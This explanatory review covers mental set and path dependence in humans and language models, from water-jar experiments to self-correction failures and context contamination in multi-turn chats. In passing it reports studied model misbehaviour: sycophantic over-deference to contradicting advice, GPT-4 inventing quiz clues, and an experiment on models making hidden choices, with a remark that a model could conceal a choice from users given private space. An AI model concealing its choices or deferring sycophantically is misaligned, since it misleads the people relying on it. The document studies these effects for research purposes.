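After solving several problems with the formula B − A − 2C, people tried to measure 20 units using jars A, B and C, which held 23, 49 and 3 units. The practised formula works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does the shorter A − C (23 − 3 = 20).

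Most people used the long formula. In *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) reports that a group of college freshmen used it in 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems of this kind. Luchins's control group, which skipped the practice, almost always used the short one.

Luchins then set a problem that the long formula could not solve. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness training, used one such problem, with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The answer is 14 − 8, while the long formula gives 9. After a problem like this, the freshmen still used the long formula for most of their solutions to the last two test problems.

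Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the test problems, and over half of them then used the simplest solution. Other remedies were less effective. Shulman reports that Luchins and Luchins tried giving people real jars and water in 1950, without much success.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, randomly assigned 81 students to different amounts of practice:

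| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both of the first two test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that defeats the long formula | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both of the last two test problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups averaged 13 or 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the trend is clear and contradicts Luchins's claim that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Practice also made students faster. Those with 40 practice problems solved the last one in about 18 seconds, while those with only one took 32 seconds to solve it.

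Using the practised formula isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose that checking whether it works takes time *t*, finding a solution from scratch takes time *T*, and the formula works with probability *p*. Trying it first takes *t* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average, so it saves time whenever

*t* < *p* × *T*

If the check takes 5 seconds, a new solution takes 30, and *p* is 0.9, trying the old formula first takes 8 seconds on average instead of 30. Shulman similarly objected that people in the experiment save very little by looking for a shortcut. In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) reanalysed Luchins's data and found they could explain all the effects by assuming that people start from existing preferences and seek the most reward in limited time.

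Time pressure made things worse. When Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only three solved the problem that the long formula can't solve. Without the pressure, 42% of children solved it. The calculation above only justifies *trying* the old formula first. When it failed, some people in these experiments declared the problem insoluble, although people who hadn't practiced the formula solved it easily.

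### Misleading associations

People can also get stuck on a wrong association. In a standard test of creativity, they look for a word that links three others, such as "match" for "tennis", "same" and "head". They do worse if the experimenter shows them misleading words beforehand.

The British quiz show *Only Connect* builds the misleading words into the puzzle. Contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four, and some clues seem to belong together but don't. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and Chelsea in a group of gay villages. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, gave 494 of these walls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 solved at most seven, while the show's contestants had solved 285. (These results are history too. They predate reasoning models and are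 no guide to how a current model would do.)

To test how much the misleading clues mattered, Alavi Naeini and colleagues randomly swapped groups between walls, which kept the obscure categories but broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. GPT-4's best score rose from 7 solved walls to 68. The overlaps were therefore an obstacle, but GPT-4 still failed on 426 walls, so most of its difficulty had other causes. Many groups depended on British trivia, and in one of the tests 6.6% of GPT-4's groups contained clues that it had made up. Nobody gave the swapped walls to people, so it isn't known whether GPT-4 was more easily misled than they were.

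This kind of fixation differs from Luchins's because both of its causes would still be present in a fresh session. The link between Churchill and Castro comes from training, and the clues that trigger it are part of the question. Luchins's subjects, by contrast, acquired their habit during the experiment, and skipping the practice prevented it.

### Irrelevant text

A long conversation often leaves text in a model's context that is irrelevant to the current question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested how such text affects seven reasoning models from 2025, using 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each model answered each question with no added text, with a random document, with a random conversation between a chatbot and another user, and with misleading text that a language model had written for that question. They filtered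 out examples in which the added text might help.

Here are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three reasoning tests:

| Added text | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Mixed reasoning (BBEH-Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 84.4% | 70.2% |
| Random document | 81.3% | 72.0% | 66.3% |
| Random conversation | 83.3% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| Misleading text | 83.2% | 69.8% | 35.2% |

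The random conversation is the most relevant condition here, because clearing the context would remove exactly this kind of text. With it, Gemini scored 12 percentage points lower on both the science and the mixed reasoning tests. The four-point drop in mathematics is less certain, because AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three points.

Lee and colleagues' headline result is a drop of "up to 80%" in "state-of-the-art models". That figure comes from testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, with the misleading text. It also depends heavily on averaging the 11 scores with the harmonic mean (11 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals), which gives low scores a lot of weight. The small model's fall from 10.2% to 0.8% on one test of tool use dominates the result. With an ordinary average, the model's overall score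 falls by about 45% instead of 81%, and Gemini's falls by 29% instead of 38%.

In the paper's results, misleading text lowered Gemini's score on a test of social stereotyping from 94% to 60.5%. A random document lowered it only to 90%, and a random conversation to 84%. The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but the evidence it cites is the drop caused by the misleading text.

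Prompting was not a reliable defence against misleading text. With such text in its context, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 without help and 25.0 with a prompting method. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for finding the useful information in the context raised it to 33.4. How much irrelevant text in the context harms a model's performance therefore depends partly on the model's weights.

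### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains a few solved problems, a model will often solve the next one in the same way. This is called in-context learning because the model learns from the prompt, without any change to its weights. Luchins found a similar effect in people, who often kept using a method after it had worked on several problems in a row.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe one likely mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Some attention components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, so if "A" came before "B" earlier in the text, "B" becomes more probable the next time "A" appears. More elaborate versions could match similar items instead of identical ones. The evidence that these components cause in-context learning is strong for small models but only correlational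 for large ones.

The copying step does not depend on whether the old continuation is still a good one. If a prompt contains five jar problems solved by B − A − 2C, that formula becomes a more probable answer to the sixth. The examples help if the sixth problem needs the same formula. They lead to a clumsy answer if A − C would also work, and to a wrong one if only A − C works. In-context learning and mental set could therefore be the same ability, called in-context learning when the pattern fits and mental set when it doesn't.

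One result from the *Only Connect* study resembles a mental set. Alavi Naeini and colleagues made easier walls from synonyms and simple categories, with no misleading clues. GPT-4 solved 471 of the 494 with no examples in the prompt, but only 304 with one example and 279 with three. If the examples were ordinary walls from the show, they may have led GPT-4 to look for wordplay where there was none. But it solved 378 with ten examples, and GPT-3.5 improved from 337 with none to 428 with ten. A mental set should get stronger with practice, as it did for Crooks and McNeil's students, so this is weak evidence at best.

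The water-jar problems would provide a better test. An experimenter could give a model the problem that the long formula can't solve in separate fresh sessions, with 0, 5 or 40 solved jar problems before it. The experiment would also need a condition with the same amount of unrelated text, because Lee and colleagues' results show that extra text can hurt performance even when it teaches no method. If only the solved jar problems made the model fail, and more of them made it fail more often, that would be a mental set.

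In *Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with the labels reversed, so that favourable reviews were marked "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but large ones tended to follow the reversed labels. Although the large models overcame a habit from training, they did so by continuing the pattern in the prompt, as the hypothesis predicts.

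A harder case is a rule that changes partway through a session. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning after a run of correct choices. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave this test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models matched or outperformed people when they received the cards as text and wrote out their reasoning, but their scores depended heavily on both conditions.

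This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model repeats whatever has been most common in its context. Switching may itself be a pattern that models have learned to continue, since human writing is full of people changing course after being told they are wrong. But that explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any successful switch could count as continuing some broader pattern.

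In the card test, the model also gets feedback when the old rule fails. Most of Luchins's test problems gave no such feedback, because the long formula still produced the right amount of water. A model could switch rules promptly after every "wrong" and still never look for a shorter method while the old one works.

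## Commitment to one's own earlier answer

Luchins's subjects kept using a method because it had worked. People also stick with an answer simply because they have already given it, and they become more confident in it without learning anything new, a tendency called choice-supportive bias.

Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A New Perceptual Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Sensory Decoding*, asked people which side of a marked line a field of moving dots was heading towards, then asked them to estimate the exact direction. Their estimates were too far towards the side they had just chosen.

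Few people have much pride at stake in judging a field of dots, and *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2007) explains the result without motives. In its model, people treat their first decision as settled and estimate the direction as if that decision were correct. Suppose someone's evidence about the direction forms a bell curve centred exactly on the line, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Her best estimate is 0. If she has just answered "right" and now ignores every direction on the left, only the right half of the curve remains, and its average is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8 degrees. This saves her some effort and keeps her answers consistent, but she has discarded possibilities she should have kept.

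Motives are a more plausible explanation for escalation of commitment, which means carrying on with a failing course of action. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played an executive who gave research money to one of two divisions of a company. They then learned how the division had done and decided how much of another $20 million it should get. Other students started at the second decision and learned that someone else had made the first. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave about $8 or $9 million. Staw thought the students who gave more were justifying their first decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several other explanations for escalation, including money already spent and how close the project seems to completion. The students who chose a division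 also presumably had reasons for preferring it, and one bad result needn't have refuted those reasons.

People can also seem committed because they look for evidence unevenly. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), people made a visual choice and could then gather more information before deciding again. They looked more at the option they had chosen and tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw.

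### Hiding the first answer

A psychologist can learn someone's first answer only by asking for it, and then the person knows she has given it. The psychologist can compare her with someone who never answered, but can't know what that person would have said. With a language model, the experimenter can record the first answer and then delete it from the context.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions with two possible answers. One example is whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then asked each question again, and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

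The second prompt also included advice from a made-up model. It gave that model's stated accuracy (from 50% to 100%) and its answer, which agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. Each question went through all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

| Advice | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
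| Blanked out | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.) The averages depend on the mix of advice, so the cleanest comparison is the row with blanked-out advice, where the model learned nothing new between the two questions. In that row, the model never changed its answer when its first answer was visible, but changed it about one time in eight when the first answer was hidden, because of random sampling and the altered wording.

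Keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so the confidence figures are better evidence of bias. Gemma's first answer came from its own probabilities for the same question, so seeing that answer again gives it no new information about the city and shouldn't change its confidence. When the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, Gemma's average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal. When the answer was visible, it was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

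Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias. The first was that the model copies whatever answer it sees. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. The second explanation was that the model relies more on text in its context than on knowledge in its weights. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was in the context. The bias was about as large as before.

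Finally, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, a difference well within chance. The bias had disappeared, even though the visible answer was the same. If anything, Gemma should have given more weight to another model's answer, which is at least some new evidence, than to its own, which is none.

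The effect in people also depends on what they believe they chose. In *Memory Attributions for Choices* (2007), Henkel and Mather found that people remembered more good features of the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had chosen a different one.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same experiment found that Gemma gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted it. If the other model has accuracy *a* and disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

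odds of first answer after advice = odds before × (1 − *a*) / *a*

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4:1 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7:1, which is 63%. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch answers. An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to cases where the right change is tiny, so 2.58 may exaggerate the typical error. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence rose only slightly too much.

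An ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, Gemma usually followed the advice when it was, say, 70% confident in its own answer, even though the prompt stated that 50% was random chance.

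People seem to make the opposite error. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* describes earlier experiments in which people based their confidence in a choice on the evidence for it and discounted the evidence against it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. But sycophancy alone should also have led the models to give too much weight to advice that agreed with them.

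The two biases partly cancel. When advice contradicted a visible first answer, Gemma's confidence in that answer was 0.086 too high. When the first answer was hidden, it was 0.30 too low, the largest error in any of the six combinations of advice and visibility. Deleting a model's first answer and then writing "a colleague thinks it's the other one" may therefore produce a worse judgement than leaving the first answer in.

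GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview were also less likely to change an answer when they could see it. Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, with the same two main conclusions. All these models are now old, so newer tests matter more than the exact percentages.

### What makes an answer the model's own

A person who makes a choice silently can still feel bound by it. A model usually needs the choice to be in its context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes telling models to choose secretly one of ten options and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run had exactly the same transcript, so no run could contain a choice that the others didn't. Once a particular choice had entered the context, the model gave it about 99.9% of the probability when asked. (A model could still keep a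 choice from the user if it had somewhere private to write it down.)

An experimenter can create a commitment by inserting an answer the model never gave into its context as if it were the model's own. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses this method to adapt Staw's experiment, attributing a questionable past decision either to the model or to someone else.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, did the same with moral dilemmas. They first recorded where each of eight models stood on a seven-point scale, then stated a different position and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the new position to its original one 91% of the time when the new position was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap between the rates for the model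 itself and another AI was 27 percentage points for Qwen-3.7-Max and only 5 for GPT-5.4.

Wang and Koch conclude that the effect is much weaker in newer models. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 supports this, but their grouping is odd. They class DeepSeek-V3.2, which showed a large effect, as older, although it came out about a year after Phi-4, which they class as newer.

They also varied the wording on 20 of the dilemmas. The wording "Note that your previous answer was X" moved GPT-4o to the planted position 80.6% of the time. Without "your", the rate was 13.3%. For GPT-5.4, the wording made almost no difference.

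When Wang and Koch then argued for the original position, seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of their converted answers. The paper describes this as defending a commitment made a round earlier. But the counter-argument came in a separate call that restated the planted position, so the model was weighing two cues, with no earlier round in its context. Presenting the position as the model's own also made no clear difference at this stage. A drive for consistency is therefore a poor explanation for why the models kept these answers.

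An earlier answer can also influence the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked another question about chess. For each pair of questions he measured

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "No"

The coupling is positive when the second answer moves towards the first. In 21 of the 22 open models, changing the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The second answer often moved away from the first. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the coupling was positive for only 19% of pairs.

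Some negative couplings make sense, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of couplings were positive when the system prompt asked it to answer as a survey respondent, and 81% were positive when Armstrong changed only that prompt to one for a helpful assistant. The meanings of the questions can't explain this change, and neither can a general drive for consistency, which should have pushed answers in the same direction under both prompts.

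The survey prompt also makes it reasonable for later answers to depend somewhat on the first. It asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, and the first answer is evidence about who that adult is.

Armstrong also compared the model's activations after "Yes" with those after "No", and found a difference that was much the same across topics. Removing this difference left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In two small Qwen models, removing it also flipped at least a third of the answers to questions asked on their own. The pattern may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to say yes or no.

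### Errors in the model's own reply

Choice-supportive bias is most harmful when the first answer is wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own reply as readily as the same error in a user's message. In the simplest example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the error is "The answer is 3". In one condition, the model's reply starts with this sentence and the model continues from there. In the other, the user writes the sentence and the model replies.

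blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% of the time when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average over 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. These models often left errors in their own replies uncorrected, even though they were able to correct them.

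Tsui inserted the errors in the main test, and many were ones the models would rarely make. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, so the 64.5% figure doesn't mean that they could have corrected that share of their natural errors.

The two conditions also differ in where the error appears. A model is expected to respond to a user's message but to continue its own reply, and the usual continuation after "The answer is 3" is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

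The effect of the word "Wait" supports this more mundane explanation. Adding it after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In human writing and reasoning traces, "Wait" often comes just before a correction, so it makes one more probable. Tsui counted such words in training data and found that the typical example contained none in several ordinary collections of example replies, but 170 in a collection written by a reasoning model. Further training on just 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. These models may seem stubborn largely because they were trained on too few examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

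### Errors that lead to more errors

A long task gives early errors more chances to do harm. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *p*^*t*. The number of steps at which this falls to 50% is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that *p* doesn't stay constant, because models make more errors as the task goes on.

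Models in one experiment received a list of common words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no errors had fallen below 50%.

To test whether the growing length of the context explained the drop in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that they contained a chosen proportion of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so a wrong earlier total did not itself cause the drop.

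Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text has learned that a record full of errors will probably be followed by more errors. Larger models were no less affected. This is closer to the copying described in the previous section than to choice-supportive bias, because the model isn't sticking to any of its earlier totals.

Reasoning models were largely unaffected by the inserted errors. This may be because they work out each step afresh before replying, or because their training rewards correct results more than likely continuations. They could also do far more steps within one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do more than 100. But o1-preview, also a reasoning model, still showed choice-supportive bias, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect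 of an earlier answer.

### Bad starts within one answer

A reasoning trace is a long text in which every word depends on the words before it, so a model can get stuck within a single answer, even in a new session.

One way to measure this is to give a model the beginning of a failed attempt and let it continue. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with competition mathematics problems. For a model with 14 billion weights, a short bad beginning opened a gap of 19.88 points in accuracy. The gap narrowed to 7.81 points when the model could also see the progress of other attempts running in parallel. The paper calls the problem the "prefix dominance trap". *ParaThinker* (2025) calls it tunnel vision, which Nikolaiev said a copied model doesn't have.

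*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) varies how much of a wrong answer a model is given to continue. For each of 131 problems, it cuts one wrong answer off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and generates 32 continuations from each point. Every model compared had solved each problem at least once, so a failure to recover can't simply mean that the model was unable to solve the problem. Training models to continue from failed beginnings improved their recovery, which suggests that getting stuck depends partly on the model's weights.

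Another remedy is to restart partway through the reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model that wrongly assumed, midway through a geometry problem, that the corners of a shape all lay on one circle. The model then spent most of its remaining reasoning trying to justify the assumption. The proposed method cuts the trace just before the mistake and has the model derive the next step again. This keeps the earlier sound work, but the software has to locate the mistake.

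A different start helps only if the model has the knowledge to do better. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) examined answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. Replacing that fact cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the wrong fact caused about half of the answers with later errors. But the models gave the right fact in only 2 of 111 cases when asked for it on its own, so deleting the answer and starting again would usually have produced another wrong fact.

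Even in a new session, the first word a model writes can affect the rest of its answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a trace with "Let" or "To" could change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning that followed, for the same question. Restarting the model gives it another chance to begin well, but its own words influence it again as soon as it starts writing.

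How much that chance is worth depends on how often the model begins badly. If 20% of new sessions end in the wrong answer, the majority answer of three sessions is wrong only about 10% of the time. If 95% do, the majority is wrong 99% of the time. The second case can happen. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked one open model an everyday question about whether to walk or drive, to which the right answer was "drive". In 210 separate runs it answered "walk" 194 times and "drive" 10 times. Extended reasoning rarely helped. (A model can be this consistent because it commits too early or because it misunderstands the question, and the counts don't distinguish between them.)

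If every restart leads to the same approach, the user can change how the response begins. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* reports that forcing different opening words produced a wider variety of approaches. Someone has to choose those openings, which a plain restart leaves to the model.

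## How a conversation contaminates its own context

A bad start can also affect a whole conversation. When a user explains what she wants a little at a time, the model often answers before it has all the details it needs. Each answer stays in the context, so when the user supplies the missing details, the model processes them together with its own earlier guesses.

This can lead to context contamination, which many papers call context pollution. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) defines it by comparing two contexts. If *U* is everything the user has written so far and *A* is all of the model's replies, contamination means that, on average over many conversations,

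*P*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *P*(correct | *U*)

In other words, the model would be more likely to answer correctly if it could see only the user's side. The inequality doesn't hold for every conversation. If the user wants a draft shortened, for example, the model needs the reply that contains the draft.

A model can also do badly in a conversation because the user left something out. That lowers both sides of the inequality, so it isn't contamination. Sheer length is harder to separate, because extra text of any kind can make a model less accurate. Suppose *F* is meaningless filler as long as the model's replies. The total loss then has two parts:

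*P*(correct | *U*) − *P*(correct | *U*, *A*) = [*P*(correct | *U*) − *P*(correct | *U*, *F*)] + [*P*(correct | *U*, *F*) − *P*(correct | *U*, *A*)]

If a model is right 80% of the time with only the user's messages, 75% with filler added and 60% with its own replies, it loses 5 points to length and 15 to the content of the replies. The drop from 80% to 60% would not by itself show that content matters, because length could cause all of it.

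### Instructions split across turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into fragments. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A model that has received the speed and the target but not the melting rate will probably answer "3 hours", and that answer is still in its context when the melting rate arrives.

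Another language model played the user. It revealed at most one fragment per turn, reworded to fit the conversation, until the model being tested answered correctly or the fragments ran out. The tested model therefore often had several chances to answer correctly, but only one when it received the whole instruction at once.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving maths word problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They ran every version ten times. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split into fragments, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.7% to 62.9% on function calls and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores.

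When the models received all the fragments as a list in a single prompt, they kept 95.1% of their original scores. Splitting the instructions had therefore removed very little information.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history had little effect on reasoning models, but in their task each turn specified exactly what to do next. Here, the models had to detect that an earlier assumption was now wrong.

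### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the drop into two parts. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude, or how well the models did in their best runs, fell by 16% on average, while unreliability, the gap between their best and worst runs, rose by 112%.

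This division depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. A model's aptitude on a problem is 100 whether it solves the problem in all ten runs or in only three, so a fall in its success rate from 100% to 30% would count entirely as lost reliability. But the result does show that the models could usually still find the right answer in some runs.

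Randomness in choosing tokens only partly explains the larger gap. When the researchers minimized that randomness, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with full instructions but about 30 with split ones. A little randomness remains even at that setting, though it seldom matters in a single answer. In a conversation, one different token early on can change a reply, which then influences all the later ones. This is path dependence in the strict sense, since every run of an instruction draws on the same fragments.

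### Answering too early

Models often gave a full answer before they had all the fragments. On the programming and maths tasks, Laban and Hayashi grouped the conversations by when the model first did so:

| First full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| In the second fifth | 40.5 |
| In the third fifth | 51.7 |
| In the fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| In the last fifth | 64.4 |

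They suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because some instructions may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve.

The rule for ending a conversation could also distort the comparison. A conversation stops as soon as the model answers correctly, so a correct first answer always comes on the final turn. If Laban and Hayashi measured progress by the turns that took place, those successes would all fall in the last group. But that wouldn't explain why the scores rise steadily through the first four groups, where every first answer would have been wrong.

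Other signs suggest that models build on their old answers instead of starting again. Correct Python programs were 27% longer on average after a split conversation than after a full instruction. Answers to several of the tasks also grew with each new attempt.

Scores did not drop in this way on a translation task. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything so far into English. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when the document came in pieces and 35.9 when it came all at once, while GPT-4o-mini's scores were about equal. New sentences add to a translation but rarely make the earlier part wrong. The harm therefore seems to occur mainly when new information requires the model to revise what it has already written.

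### How much of the drop is contamination

Length can't be the main cause of the drop. Laban and Hayashi rewrote each of 31 instructions in versions with two to eight fragments, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all of them. Both models became much less reliable with just two fragments, when the conversation was still very short.

Scattered information is a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps the model has trouble putting together facts from five different messages, whatever it wrote in between. To find out, we can look at a version in which the user repeated all the fragments in one final message. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

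| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All fragments in a single prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split conversation, then all fragments repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |

In the middle row, the last message contains everything the model needs, just as the single prompt does. The main difference is the conversation before it, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18, roughly half of each model's total drop. The models recovered the other half once the information was in one place, although the final message also gave them an extra attempt.

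The harm from the earlier conversation includes any effect of its length and of the user's scattered messages, so it is an upper estimate of the harm from the content of the replies. But these conversations were short, so length probably accounts for little of the harm.

Spreading information across turns also causes the position effects described earlier. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents on every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third. A model can therefore neglect a fact because it came in the middle of the conversation, even if none of the model's replies was wrong.

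### Scores of later models

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports results for a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, on all 107 of the database problems. It solved 94.4% of them with the full instruction and 56.1% in a split conversation. GPT-4.1 had scored 93.0% and 46.0%. The prompts in the newer test specified the query format more precisely, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

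GPT-5.4-mini scored 83.0% on 100 programming problems in split conversations. The best of the original 15 models had scored 72.6%, again with less precise instructions about format.

The same paper gives lower scores for several larger models, such as 60.4% for GPT-5.4 and 51.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These aren't comparable with the scores above, because the researchers chose problems that GPT-5.2 had often failed and had the other models take over near the end of its unsuccessful conversations.

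Deleting GPT-5.4-mini's own replies raised its score on the database problems to 69.2%. By the definition above, contamination accounts for about 13 of the 38 points it lost in conversation, or roughly a third.

The cause of the rest of the loss is less clear. The researchers noticed that the simulated user sometimes distorted a fragment or left out a detail when rewording it. Laban and Hayashi's control, which put all the fragments in one prompt, would not reveal these errors because it used the fragments' original wording. When they inspected 200 conversations, they found that such errors rarely mattered. The newer paper also used GPT-5 to look for missing information in 25 of the hardest database problems and found none, although that check catches only clear cases.

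### Contamination in real conversations

Simulated users differ from real ones in important ways. A real user may change the subject, or tell the model directly that it has misunderstood her. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for contamination in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the SynAnchors study of anchoring.)

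GPT-5.2 wrote 729 responses in 150 of these conversations, each five to ten exchanges long. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each response along with the conversation before it and judged whether the model's earlier replies had clearly made that response worse. It flagged 104 of the 729 responses (14.3%), in 59 of the 150 conversations (39.3%).

| Type | What the model does | Flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
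| Intent override | Follows the task or assumptions of an earlier reply instead of the latest instruction | 39 |
| Code carryover | Reuses incorrect code, or syntax from the wrong programming language | 30 |
| Factual carryover | Repeats a false claim from an earlier reply | 27 |
| Reasoning carryover | Repeats or exaggerates a pattern of reasoning or style | 6 |
| Formula carryover | Reuses a formula where it doesn't apply | 1 |

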